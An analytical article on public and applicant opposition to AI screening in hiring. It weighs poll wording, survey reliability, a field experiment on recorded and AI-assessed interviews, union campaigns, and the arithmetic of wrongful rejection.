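# Opposition to the use of AI to screen job applications

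## The August 2026 report and how AI screening works

AI screening is the use of software to score, rank, filter or reject job applicants before a person judges them, or instead of a person. It includes programs that read CVs or mark online tests, and first interviews that use a chatbot or recorded questions instead of a human interviewer. Employers usually buy the software from specialist vendors, and most often say they use it because one vacancy can draw hundreds of applications. Many applicants object that the software rejects qualified people, that it discriminates, that employers keep its workings secret, and that no human makes the decision.

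On 6 August 2026, the technology news site TechRadar published *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*, which drew on a poll of 4,926 adults in Great Britain that the research company YouGov conducted on 30 July. In the poll, 64% of respondents said it was unacceptable for employers to filter job applications with AI, and 70% preferred a face-to-face interview to one over video.

### The poll behind the headline

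*Majority think AI job sift is ‘unacceptable’* (2026), in the trade magazine The Global Recruiter, gave fuller results. It reported that 26% found the practice acceptable, which leaves about a tenth who chose neither answer. Acceptance was 30% in middle-class households and 20% in working-class ones, two groups that British pollsters define by occupation. Asked what kind of interview they would want if they had one tomorrow, 70% of people said in person, 16% video and 6% telephone. Between 22% and 24% of people in the age groups under 50 favoured a remote interview, compared with 11% of those aged 50 to 64 and 4% of those over 65, who are mostly past looking for work. TechRadar saw no notable regional difference on interviews, although its figures for preferring in-person interviews range from 60% in London to 73% in Scotland.

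The wording of the AI question matters more than any of these splits. YouGov asked whether people thought it "acceptable or unacceptable" for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants for roles". That could equally describe a program that discards half the applications unread or one that ranks them for a recruiter who then reads every one. Someone who answered "unacceptable" may have had either in mind. By contrast, people surveyed for *Recruitment rewired*, a report by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs.

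The headline goes further than the poll. The sample was of adults in general, so it included pensioners and people who last applied for a job decades ago, and the reported breakdowns (class, age, region) do not separate out people who have been through AI screening. "Hit back" is too strong for respondents who only called a practice unacceptable, which takes less effort than abandoning an application or bringing a claim. "Plans" is also an odd word, given how many employers already screen this way. The 64% figure itself is still sound. In a random sample of nearly 5,000 people, the margin of error would be a little over one percentage point, so a clear majority of the British public does dislike the idea as the poll described it, although that description was loose.

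### Burnham's remarks and the industry's replies

The poll followed remarks that Andy Burnham made on the careers podcast *Jimmy's Jobs of the Future* soon after becoming prime minister. Burnham said recruitment had changed since the pandemic, "not necessarily for the better". On AI and the sifting of CVs, he said hiring did not feel to him to be getting fairer, and Futurescot reported that he had his own children's experience in mind. He was more critical of interviews over Zoom or Teams, asking, "How does a young person shine in that situation?" The News International's *Zoom interviews fail young job seekers* (2026) reported alongside his remarks that more than one million 16- to 25-year-olds were outside work and education.

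Burnham conflated AI screening with Zoom interviews conducted by a human, although the poll treated the two separately. *Automated Job Interviews and the Implications for Young Jobseekers* ranks interview formats by how depersonalised they are. It places the live video call one step from the face-to-face meeting, because two people still talk in real time and no AI tool takes part in the decision. The 70% who want to meet an interviewer in person were giving a view on video interviews, and their answer does not add to the case against software that reads CVs.

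In reply, Maxine Bligh of the Recruitment and Employment Confederation (REC), the recruiters' trade body, agreed that new technology must not come at the expense of fairness and transparency. She called AI tools "helpful, even essential" for very large numbers of applications, but said that making the right decision still takes skill. She advised recruiters to "go digital where it matters and human where it counts".

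Vendors defended AI screening more bluntly. Young (2026), in *Oleeo chief defends AI screening as 2.5 jobseekers chase each vacancy*, quoted Charles Hipps, founder of a vendor whose customers include NHS trusts and police forces. Hipps argued that recruiters were making quick decisions from job titles and qualifications long before AI, and that removing the software would leave them with just as many applications and fewer tools to handle them. Euan Cameron, who runs the Glasgow screening company Willo, told Futurescot that young people lack work because entry-level jobs and the right skills are scarce, whatever the recruitment process. He also doubted that the traditional interview deserves its reputation, because a manager who sees identical candidates at nine in the morning and at five, after a day of meetings, will not give them the same interview.

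Martyn Redstone, writing on the political site ConservativeHome, made the most developed case. He argued that a human interviewer who rejects someone over an accent leaves no record, whereas testers can measure and recalibrate an algorithm. Banning the tools, in his view, would return decisions to unexamined human preference. Redstone is head of responsible AI at Warden AI, which audits automated hiring systems for risks, so his company sells the remedy he proposes and would lose its market if employers gave up the tools. His argument still has force, because an auditor can run the same CV through a program twice with one detail changed but cannot test a manager that way. However, it supports only software that has been audited, and Redstone himself concedes the risk in "unverified software". He also interprets Burnham as calling on employers to abandon AI screening, which goes well beyond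 the quoted remarks about sifting.

### One application, step by step

Products differ, and few employers use every stage below. In this invented example of how the stages work together, Dana and 253 other people apply for a job as a payroll administrator.

The software first parses Dana's CV, extracting the text and sorting it into fields such as employer, dates, job title and qualifications. Mistakes in parsing carry through to every later step. *1 in 3 recruiters admit AI tools is filtering out top talent*, a report by the British job site CV-Library, advises applicants to avoid text boxes, graphics and tables because AI tools have difficulty interpreting them. Dana has listed the payroll software she knows in a table, and the parser loses most of it.

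The next step applies knock-out rules, which automatically reject applicants who fail a fixed condition, such as having a licence, a certificate or the right to work in the country. This step does not require AI, since the employer writes the condition and a computer checks the applicant's answer on a form. Suppose 54 people fail here, leaving Dana and 199 others.

The software then works out a match score, a number for how well each application fits the posting. The crudest method counts words that the CV and the posting share. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* describes tools that combine keyword matching with algorithmic scoring, often with little transparency about how they work. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the regulator's report, the usual product is a "fit" score: the program analyses written applications and skills tests,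 then applies weights that the recruiter has set for features such as being adaptable or resourceful. In its simplest form such a score is a weighted sum,

match score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where each x is the applicant's mark out of 100 on one feature and each w is the weight of that feature, the weights adding up to 1. Say the employer gives payroll experience a weight of 0.5, software skills 0.3 and adaptability 0.2. Dana earns 80 for experience and 70 for adaptability, but only 40 for software, because of the lost table. Her score is 40 + 12 + 14 = 66. Had the parser read the table and the program given her 90 for software, she would have had 81. Had the recruiter cared less about software and set the weights at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the same faulty reading would have produced 73. Dana will see none of these numbers.

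Newer tools use a grade from a large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, alongside keyword matching or instead of it. The program gives the model the job description, the application and a set of instructions, and the model returns a grade, often with reasons. Unlike a keyword search, a model can recognise that someone who "ran month-end pay for 300 staff" has payroll experience even if the word *payroll* never appears. Hipps tells Young something similar, that good technology looks for evidence of skills and transferable capability and then shows the recruiter why it has highlighted an applicant. But a model can only grade the text it receives, which still doesn't include Dana's table.

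MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* surveyed 1,000 American human resources staff and found that 51% used AI to flag "risky" candidates, such as people who change jobs often or have gaps in their employment.

Once the software has scored every application, it ranks them, and the employer applies a cut-off, which can be a score or a place in the ranking. Dana's score of 66 puts her 61st of 200 applicants. She passes if the employer accepts every score above 60, but not if it accepts only the top 40. With a cut-off by rank, her result also depends on who else applied. Among 100 applicants of the same general quality, she would have come about 30th and passed. A cut-off can also be informal, as when a recruiter starts at the top of the list and stops after finding enough good candidates.

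The 40 who pass may then face an AI interview. AB magazine, which serves accountants, describes two common kinds. In one, candidates record answers to preset questions, and AI, people or both review them later. In the other, a chatbot asks the questions, often by text. Large employers use AI interviews most, especially for early-career jobs that attract hundreds or thousands of applicants. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on these methods, describes recorded interviews as replacing face-to-face ones and AI assessment of the answers as already widespread. When AI assesses the recordings, it scores and ranks the candidates again. A handful of them may then meet a manager.

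### Three ways to divide the work

Dana's 66 can lead to quite different treatment depending on who acts on it.

In some firms, AI decides alone. The system compares Dana's score with the cut-off and sends the rejection, and nobody at the company knows she applied. In others, AI filters out some applicants and a person chooses among the rest. A recruiter carefully reads the top 40 applications and never opens Dana's. Such an employer can truthfully say that a person picked everyone it hired, even though software rejected Dana. In the remaining firms, AI advises and a person decides. The recruiter sees Dana's score of 66 but opens her CV anyway, notices a table listing payroll software and moves her up the list.

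Vendors tend to describe their products as advisory. Hipps spoke of giving recruiters "a prioritised view without automatically filtering anybody out". He gave the example of a customer, the technology company Sopra Steria, whose recruiters had more than 1,100 applications to review. By the vendor's own account, the software halved the screening time and agreed with expert human judgement 90% of the time. If that figure counts applications, the software and the experts disagreed on about 110 of them. Recruiters can correct those if they read all 1,100, but if they read only the top of the list they will miss some without knowing it.

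Employers often let software that is meant to advise them effectively make the decision. The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated decisions even though a person submitted them, because the legal test is whether human involvement was meaningful.

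According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the same report, the regulator contacted 37 employers during 2025 and received documents, explanations and some live demonstrations. Most of the employers thought it unlikely that they were making automated decisions, but the regulator concluded that 16 (43%) probably were. That figure is not a national rate, because the ICO had picked employers that seemed likely to use such tools, partly from case studies on vendors' websites. The exercise was voluntary and, according to the ICO's *Key findings*, did not cover what happened to applicants. It is still better evidence of how employers screened applicants than a questionnaire would be, because the regulator looked at how the work was done and found that many employers had misdescribed it.

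### How common it is

Most figures on adoption come from surveys by companies with a stake in hiring. MyPerfectResume and Resume Genius sell résumé-building software, and reports that machines read résumés first help them sell it. CV-Library runs a job site, and Zinc, whose survey the ICO cites, sells background checks. Bramwell (2026) covered an earlier Resume Genius survey in the press article *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. The American surveys all used the online polling service Pollfish.

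| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI | Rejection by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyPerfectResume, March 2026 | 1,000 US human resources staff | 73% in hiring decisions | 65% say AI rejects applicants before a person sees them |
| Resume Genius, in Bramwell, reported March 2026 | 1,000 US hiring managers | 79% somewhere in hiring; 35% to screen or rank applications | 19% screen some out by rules that people set; 6% let AI advance or reject with limited human review |
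| Resume Genius, June 2026 | US hiring managers and team members; sample given as both 1,500 and 1,000 | 87% somewhere in hiring; 58% to screen résumés | no figure |
| CV-Library | nearly 500 UK recruiters | 83% to speed up hiring | no comparable figure |
| Zinc, in the ICO report | 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals | no figure | 37% automate rejections entirely |

It seems safe to say that a large majority of employers in these samples use AI somewhere in hiring. That includes writing job advertisements and booking interviews, so the share that uses it to screen applicants is smaller. The reported share using AI to screen résumés was 35% in one Resume Genius survey and 58% in another within months. The later survey also questioned members of hiring teams, and a change in who answered or how the question was worded could account for much of the difference.

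The figures for automatic rejection are much less reliable. About two-thirds of MyPerfectResume's sample described software that turns applicants away, compared with about a quarter of the sample in the survey that Bramwell reported. MyPerfectResume's 65% consists of 26% of respondents who said AI rejects up to a quarter of applicants, 25% who said between a quarter and a half, 11% who said between a half and three-quarters, and 3% who said more. Only 5% said AI rejects nobody. In the survey that Bramwell reported, the quarter consists of the 19% and the 6% in the table. Another 32% said AI recommends or ranks applicants while people make all final decisions, and 22% said AI does purely administrative work, which brings the total who use AI to 79%.

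American practice cannot have differed that much between two surveys published so close together. The gap more likely comes from the answers the surveys offered. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list could honestly say that AI ranks and people decide, if asked to choose a description, and could also honestly say yes if asked whether AI rejects applicants before anyone sees them. The ICO found similar confusion among the employers it examined. Neither 25% nor 65% is a measured rate of automatic rejection, and the true share depends heavily on whether an application nobody opens counts as rejected.

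Axios cites data from Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, that about 63% of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system. Yet only 18% of the hiring managers in the June Resume Genius survey reported using AI-assisted video interviews. Both can be true because each applicant deals with many employers, so most applicants can encounter a practice that only a minority of employers use. For example, if each employer has an 18% chance of using an AI interview, someone who interviews with five employers has a 63% chance (1 − 0.82⁵) of having at least one, though the exact match with Greenhouse's figure is a coincidence.

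Employers will probably use more AI in recruitment, at least in Britain. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites an Institute of Student Employers survey in which 70% of employers expected to increase their use of AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years. *Andy Burnham Is Right About Bad Interviews and Wrong About the Camera* (Flanagan, 2026), a training company's blog post, cites a BBC report for LinkedIn's figure that 89% of UK recruiters plan to use more AI in hiring this year. Employers may not follow through on these plans, and LinkedIn has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells recruiting tools.

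Employers mainly defend AI screening by pointing to the volume of applications, which the evidence shows has risen. Axios reports that the recruiting-software firm Ashby puts the number of applications per hire at roughly 291, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. Redstone cites figures from Greenhouse showing an average of 254 applicants per role and a 412% rise in applications per recruiter, but does not say when the rise began. The two firms' measures differ slightly because some roles close without a hire, and both presumably use data from their own customers. The growth is partly due to applicants sending more applications, helped by one-click forms and AI, and partly to a weak job market. Young cites figures from the Office for National Statistics showing 2.5 unemployed people per UK vacancy in March to May 2026, up from 2.3 a year before.

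At two minutes each, reading 254 applications for one vacancy takes about eight and a half hours, a long working day. A recruiter with 20 such vacancies would need a month. Redstone's warning that reading hundreds of applications by hand is "a recipe for administrative paralysis" is therefore fair for that recruiter but too strong for a single vacancy.

Heavy competition also makes rejection rates a poor guide to what the software does. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026), published on 27 November, reported that AI filtering rejects the vast majority of applications. One in 20 of 254 applicants is about 13 people. An employer with time for 13 interviews will reject the other 241 applicants whether a program or a person chooses whom to interview.

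## Disapproval, withdrawal and organised protest

When journalists write that workers are "hitting back" or "pushing back" at AI screening, they may be describing disapproval, withdrawal or collective action. Workers disapprove when they tell a pollster that the practice is unfair or unacceptable. They withdraw when they abandon an application or decide not to send one. They act collectively, usually through a trade union, to make employers or lawmakers change the practice. Widespread disapproval is weak evidence that many people withdraw or organise, because disapproving takes a few seconds, while withdrawing means giving up a chance at a job and collective action needs an organisation with members.

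Journalists often blur the distinction between disapproval, withdrawal and organised protest. Hogg (2024) reported poll results under the heading "Workers fighting back against AI" in the Fortune article *British unions want new law to stop firms from using AI*. Hale (2026) described workers as "pushing back" at companies that insist on AI interviews in the TechRadar article *It would make me think twice about applying*, although people who think twice about applying may still apply.

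### What people tell pollsters

The Global Recruiter's *Less than one in four people think AI to screen and select* covers a British survey from the 2026 market report by ThriveMap, a company that sells pre-hire assessments. In the survey, 49% of respondents called AI an unfair way to screen and select candidates, and 22% called it fair. Asked who should make recruitment decisions, 41% wanted humans alone, 32% thought AI could support the decision if humans were involved, and 14% were happy for AI to decide.

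Half of the people in this survey thought AI screening unfair, but 46% would accept AI in the decision, more than the 41% who would not, so a union and a vendor could both fairly cite it. The fairness question is as vague as YouGov's about what the software does, while the question about who should decide includes an option that keeps a person involved. The gap between calling AI screening unfair and wanting humans alone to decide was widest among the over-55s, at 66% against 45%. At least a fifth of that group therefore objected to the practice without choosing the answer that would end it.

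ThriveMap's founder, Christopher Platts, said the youngest workers were as wary as the oldest and suggested that the younger ones may have had poor experiences. The two groups did give similar answers about who should decide, with 44% of 18- to 24-year-olds and 45% of over-55s wanting humans alone to do so. On fairness, however, the young were close to the average (51% against 49%) and well below the over-55s, so there is little extra wariness for bad experiences to explain.

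Differences in wording seem to matter even more between surveys. In 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, polled more than 2,300 UK adults with YouGov. Hogg reported that 77% opposed using AI to make hiring decisions. YouGov's poll of July 2026 asked about AI that would "help narrow down" applicants, and 64% found that unacceptable. The job site Totaljobs asked 2,002 UK workers about a job for which AI drives only "a small part of the process", and 52% said they would be comfortable applying. Going by these figures, a large majority against AI becomes a small majority comfortable with it as its role shrinks from making the decision to playing a small part. Some of the difference must have other causes, because the surveys took place at different times and Totaljobs questioned workers rather than all adults. The Totaljobs survey is probably the oldest, since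 47% of its respondents had not yet used AI.

| Survey | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUC and YouGov, 2024, in Hogg | over 2,300 UK adults | AI making hiring decisions | 77% opposed |
| YouGov, July 2026, in TechRadar | 4,926 adults in Great Britain | AI helping to narrow down applicants | 64% unacceptable |
| ThriveMap, 2026, in The Global Recruiter | UK respondents, number not published there | whether AI screening and selection is fair | 49% unfair, 22% fair |
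| ThriveMap, 2026, in The Global Recruiter | the same | who should make the decision | 41% humans alone, 46% some role for AI |
| Totaljobs, undated | 2,002 UK workers | applying where AI drives a small part of the process | 52% comfortable |

King's College London, which has no hiring product to sell, ran a cleaner test of wording in the survey for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), which split 2,000 UK respondents into two halves in April. In one half, 60% said AI tools were making people's ability to think for themselves worse, while 27% of the other half said this of their own ability. Part of the gap arises because only the question about oneself offered the answer "I don't use AI tools". Even so, people seem readier to see harm to others than to themselves, and most polls on AI screening ask about applicants in general.

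King's did not ask the public about AI screening; the closest it came was to ask about AI's wider effects. Of the public, 45% disagreed that AI would lead to more diversity and inclusion in the workforce, while 25% agreed. AI was expected to make corporate decisions less transparent and accountable by 52% of the public and 60% of employers. In addition, 48% of the public said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies altogether. Some of the disapproval of AI screening is therefore probably a dislike of AI in general.

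What people say they would do is a poor guide to what they later do. According to Hogg's summary of a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, two-thirds of Americans would not apply for a job where the employer used AI in hiring. Three years later, 63% of American job seekers said an AI system had interviewed them. The two samples differ, since most adults are not looking for work, but AI interviews would have been very hard to run if people had refused on the scale Pew recorded.

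### What job seekers want changed

The 63% comes from *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), a survey published in May by the hiring-software company Greenhouse. Greenhouse concluded that candidates "aren't rejecting AI" but the way employers use it, because only 19% of its 1,200 American respondents wanted less AI in hiring. The answer options were less neutral than that conclusion suggests. According to Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026), the most popular were more AI with stronger human oversight (22%) and the same amount of AI with more transparency (21%). Both paired AI with a safeguard, so a respondent who cared mainly about oversight had to choose more AI to get it.

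The survey is more useful on particular complaints. Of the job seekers whom AI had evaluated, 70% said employers had not clearly told them it would be used, and 21% found out only once the interview began. When asked what would help, 46% wanted the option of a human interview. Greenhouse assures employers that most candidates would not use that option, but gives no figure to support this. Equal shares of job seekers felt they had faced bias from AI and from human interviewers, at 36% for age and 27% for race or ethnicity.

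Greenhouse surveyed another 2,832 job seekers in five countries later in the year. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reported that between 88% and 92% in each market wanted at least one legal requirement for AI interviews. The most popular were advance notice (55%), human review before a rejection (52%) and an explanation of what the AI scores (48%). An employer could meet all three requirements and still use the software.

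People who had been through an AI interview were fairly positive about it. For each format (a live AI conversation, written questions, and recorded video that AI scores), between 68% and 71% of those who had tried it said it let them show their skills well. The figure for their most recent human interview was 76%, and 90% of respondents reported at least one problem with that interview, most often that the interviewer had decided on first impressions. The gap is small, which counts in favour of AI interviews, but their ratings are inflated by an unknown amount because people who refused to take one could not rate it.

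### How many say they have walked out

In Greenhouse's May survey, 38% of American job seekers said they had left a hiring process because it included an AI interview, and another 12% said they would. TechRadar's *Most AI in hiring today is making a bad system worse* gave a figure of 30% for Britain. It described the sample as nearly 3,000 people in the UK, but Greenhouse's 2,950 respondents came from five countries, and 1,200 were American.

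The most common reason for leaving was a recorded video interview that AI scored with no human present (33%). Other reasons were employers' failure to disclose how they would use AI (27%), AI monitoring during the process (26%) and a compulsory AI-led interview (26%). In *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round* (Burleigh, 2026), Sharawn Tipton, Greenhouse's chief people officer, argued that candidates leave because of bad experiences with bad AI, not because of AI itself. The complaint about disclosure supports her argument, but the objection to a compulsory AI interview does not clearly support it, because better software would still leave the applicant with no person to talk to.

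Other surveys found far less withdrawal. In The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026), the careers company Careerminds UK asked 1,000 full-time workers what they would do if an employer told them that their first interview would be with AI. Some 5.5% would definitely withdraw and 5.7% probably would, a total of 11.2%. Another 33.4% would go ahead but feel uncomfortable, 24.5% said it would depend on the role or salary, and 30.9% would continue without hesitation. The article opens by describing 69.1% of workers as "uneasy", but that figure includes everyone except those who would continue without hesitation. Excluding those who said it would depend on the role or salary, it is 44.6%.

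In a later survey, Greenhouse asked what people would do if no human conversation were available at first. Only 10% would withdraw, while 36% would prefer to send a written application and 27% would choose an AI interview. This question is closer to the choice most applicants face, since at least four in five respondents in every country had been rejected in the past year without speaking to anyone at the company. In V2 Radio's *Unemployed Britons turning up to job interviews*, a representative of the interview-software vendor HireVue similarly doubted that an employer with 1,000 applicants would ever have spoken to them all. Most of those applicants would otherwise have had no conversation with the employer, so comparing the software with a good human interview overstates what the old system offered them.

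### Why the self-reports can be too high

The 38% and the 11.2% are compatible because they measure different things. Greenhouse asked active job seekers whether they had ever withdrawn, and that share grows as people apply for more jobs, as does the share who have ever met an AI interviewer. If a job seeker has a 5% chance of refusing each AI interview, the chance of refusing at least one in ten is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An employer who expected 38% of its own applicants to leave, based on Greenhouse's figure, could therefore be wrong by a factor of seven or eight. Real refusals will cluster more than this, since some people refuse every time and others never do, but the share of people who have ever refused is still a different measure from the share of interviews refused.

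Self-reports can also be wrong about why applicants withdrew. Applicants drop out of every hiring process because they find another job, lose interest or miss an email. Someone who was already losing interest when invited to an AI interview may sincerely remember the AI as the reason. Respondents who dislike the practice can also say they would withdraw as a form of protest, without giving up a chance at a job as they would by declining a real invitation.

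The true withdrawal rate could still be high. People can also overstate their willingness to go through with an interview, and the best evidence on actual behaviour shows that a great many applicants leave.

### A field experiment on real applicants

In a study from Monash University in Australia, Avery and colleagues observed what applicants did instead of asking them. They advertised three real technology jobs (programmer, web designer and content creator) on American job boards from April 2024 and received 3,296 applications. The researchers emailed applicants to say they had passed the first screening stage, and randomly assigned them to different next steps.

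A control group only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and a small group had to book a live Zoom interview with a person. Everyone else had to record answers alone on a commercial platform used by more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies. They had a minute to practise each of five questions and up to two minutes to answer it. The Zoom interviewer read out the same questions and could not depart from them. Half of the recorded interviews were audio and half were video. Within each format, the researchers told some applicants that AI would assess them and others that the hiring team would.

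| Next step | Applicants | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 667 | 85% |
| Live Zoom interview | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded audio, human assessment | 653 | about 44% |
| Recorded audio, AI assessment | 643 | about 42% |
| Recorded video, human assessment | 598 | about 39% |
| Recorded video, AI assessment | 641 | about 36% |

Across the four recorded formats, 40% of people finished, 45 percentage points below the control group. That gap overstates the objection to recording, because any interview takes more effort than the click required of the control group. The 28-point gap between recorded interviews and live ones on Zoom is a better measure. Only 94 people were in the Zoom group, so its 68% completion rate has a margin of error of about nine points either way. A footnote in the working paper gives different completion rates, 79% for live interviews and 47% for recorded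 ones, but the gap is similar, at 32 points. Reminder emails made no detectable difference, so forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation.

Completion was three points lower among applicants told that AI would assess their recording, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of about seven points. Completion was six points lower for video than for audio, and that difference probably was not chance. Most of the people who left therefore seem to have objected to talking to a screen alone, whether AI or a person would assess the recording. Surveys rarely separate this objection from opposition to AI assessment. In Greenhouse's survey, for example, the most common reason for leaving was recorded video scored by AI with no human present, which combines both. The experiment did not test how applicants react to an AI agent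 that talks back.

### What the employer loses and gains

In the experiment, recorded interviews deterred the most qualified applicants at roughly the same rate as everyone else. This gives little support for the belief, held by some employers who welcome drop-outs, that the least serious applicants leave first. Among applicants whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% of the control group stayed in the process, but only 44% of those asked for a recorded interview completed it. Among those with at least 14 years' experience, the figures were 89% and 36%. The working paper's summary correctly stresses that recorded interviews deter the most qualified, but because others dropped out at a similar rate, the average quality of the pool need not fall. Even so, an employer's single strongest applicant had less than an even chance of finishing.

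Recorded interviews also deterred more women than men. Men and women in the control group were equally likely to continue, but men were 5.1 percentage points more likely than women to complete a recorded interview, and the remaining pool was about five points more male. The researchers found no similar pattern by race.

The employer benefited when the interviews were scored. Avery and colleagues had the platform's AI and four professional recruiters independently score 1,019 completed interviews. The AI analysed only transcripts, not faces or voices. Its scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would have a new job, a senior post or, if previously unemployed, any job a year later. Shortlists based on AI scores also contained over ten percentage points more women, and over seven points more applicants from groups the researchers counted as under-represented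 in technology, mainly Black and Hispanic Americans. For women, this would more than make up for the loss at the recording stage, provided the employer followed the AI's ranking.

The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a candidate's first answer influenced the marks for later ones. This supports Euan Cameron's point about tired managers. One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers measured success a year later in the labour market at large, where many large employers used the same platform. If some of them also used its scores to choose whom to hire, a high score would predict getting a job partly because it helped people get one. The measure also doesn't show how well anybody did the work.

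The arguments for AI assessment and against recorded interviews can both be right, because an employer could have a person ask the questions and still use AI to score the transcripts. This would take up the interviewers' time, which recorded interviews are meant to save.

### Why people who object still apply

To find out why applicants dropped out, Avery and colleagues used a simple rule. A person goes through with an interview if

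probability of success × value of the job − costs ≥ outside options,

where costs include time, effort and the unpleasantness of the process, and outside options are whatever else the person could do instead.

Suppose this time that Dana, the payroll applicant, is out of work and has reached the interview stage. She values the job at £10,000 more than her present situation, has a 2% chance of getting it, and would pay £50 to avoid the interview. Her expected gain is £200 − £50 = £150. This is more than the £30 value of the best other use of her afternoon, so she goes ahead. Tom, who already has a job, dislikes the interview just as much but values the move at only £5,000. His expected gain is £100 − £50 = £50, so he goes ahead too.

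If the employer switches to recorded interviews and invites more people, the chance of success falls to 1.2%. Dana's gain drops to £120 − £50 = £70, which is still above £30. Tom's drops to £60 − £50 = £10, which is below £30, so he withdraws. The employer's data would show that Dana took part, and the employer might conclude that she had no objection, although she objects as much as Tom does.

Some evidence suggests that applicants think a recorded interview gives them a lower chance of success. In a follow-up, the researchers showed 606 people with suitable skills an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview for the same jobs. Those with the live invitation guessed that the employer had invited 21% of applicants, while those with the recorded one guessed 35%. The recorded group also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8 in the live group. The two groups'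 guesses about pay, working conditions and the effort involved hardly differed. A general discomfort with technology did not significantly predict who would drop out.

The follow-up also shows that people can overstate their willingness to take part. Participants rated their likelihood of completing the recorded interview at 8 out of 10 on average, but only 40% of the real applicants completed it. Counting only participants who answered 9 or 10 gives 47%, which is much closer to the real rate and suggests that people who say they are moderately likely to take part often don't.

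It is harder to confirm that outside options matter, which is the part of the rule that separates Dana from Tom. Participants who expected more interviews or better pay elsewhere were no less likely to say they would complete the recording. This is a weak test, because the question was hypothetical and the participants might not have been looking for work. Several other results suggest that outside options do matter. A quarter of Careerminds' respondents said their decision would depend on the role or salary. In a survey by the recruitment firm Omni, covered by IT Brief UK, 52% of baby boomers and 35% of Generation X said their view of heavy AI use would depend on the role or organisation. Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, reported that the people staying away were those already in work.

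Some people refuse AI interviews even when they need work. Burleigh (2025), in *AI is doing job interviews now*, reported that some unemployed professionals were refusing them outright because they found them dehumanising and took them as a sign of a bad company culture. These professionals either found the interviews a heavy burden or placed a low value on a job with such an employer. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how common refusal is. Other unemployed applicants may take part because they need work, so their participation is poor evidence of consent.

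### What unions have asked for

The TUC represents 48 unions with 5.5 million members. In April 2024 it published what it called a "ready-to-go" bill on AI at work, after setting up a task force that included the Alan Turing Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work. Hogg described the bill as an attempt to stop employers from using AI to hire, manage and fire staff. The specific demand in his article was narrower: a ban on software that claims to read applicants' emotions from their facial expressions or tone of voice. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who supported the bill, called such systems "pseudo-science". Such a ban would not cover the match score that ranked Dana's CV or the transcript scoring in the Monash experiment.

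The TUC also pressed for consultation. In its poll with YouGov, seven in ten people thought employers should consult workers before introducing AI in the workplace. Unions usually gain influence over a new technology this way, because consultation lets them negotiate before the employer has bought the system. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, warned that Britain could become "an international outlier" as other countries regulated. The campaign had a proposal and public support, but could point to no concession from employers on hiring software. Hogg observed that firms had typically gone ahead with using AI to manage staff.

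Applicants probably struggle to organise largely because they are not yet employees. Employees can stop work together and leave their employer with nobody to do it. Applicants can only stop applying, which an employer with too many applications may welcome. Careerminds calculated that 56 of 500 applicants might walk away from an AI interview, leaving 444. Even if 60% of 254 applicants left, as in the Monash experiment, about 100 would remain for 13 interview places.

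Applicants are also rivals. If 40 people with equal chances reach the interview stage for one job, each has a 2.5% chance of getting it. If ten refuse an AI interview in protest, that rises to 3.3% for each of the other 30. The more people join a boycott, the more an applicant gains by breaking it. Applicants have no workplace to meet in and usually don't know each other's names, and whoever gets the job leaves the group. Many don't know there is anything to protest, given how few employers told Greenhouse's respondents about the AI beforehand.

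Applicants are poorly placed to bargain with an employer, but the TUC's campaign shows that others can organise on their behalf. Union members have a reason to pay for such a campaign because they meet the same software when they change jobs or apply for promotion. Applicants' weak bargaining position matters less when unions seek a change in the law, which would also protect applicants who belong to no union. Applicants who have never met can also join the same lawsuit. Consultation is less reliable for them because the staff whom an employer consults already have jobs there, and may care more about software that monitors their own work than about software that rejects applicants. They may even welcome a screening tool that reduces the number of CVs they have to read.

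Applicants who withdraw individually may still put some pressure on employers by harming their reputations. Tipton told Burleigh that people tell friends about a bad AI interview or post about it online. In Greenhouse's May survey, 34% of candidates thought worse of the employer after an AI interview, though 38% thought better of it. When an applicant closes the browser tab, the employer sees an unfinished interview but not the reason for it.

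## Wrongful rejection, by one employer and by many

Critics argue that employers should not use AI screening because it rejects qualified people whom a human recruiter would have kept. The software does reject qualified people, but so does any method of choosing 13 interviewees from 254 applicants. It is less clear that a recruiter would have kept them, because recruiters make mistakes too. Another concern is that when many employers use similar software, they can all wrongly reject the same applicant, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than recruiters do.

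### Error and scarcity

A wrongful rejection occurs when an employer rejects a qualified applicant. Suppose an employer has 20 interview places and 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified. A perfect screen would give every place to a qualified applicant and still reject the other 180 qualified applicants. The table compares a perfect screen with a fairly good one and with random selection.

| Screen | Qualified people among the 20 interviewed | Wrongful rejections | A qualified applicant's chance of an interview |
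|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Fairly good | 15 | 185 | 7.5% |
| Lottery | about 4 | about 196 | 2% |

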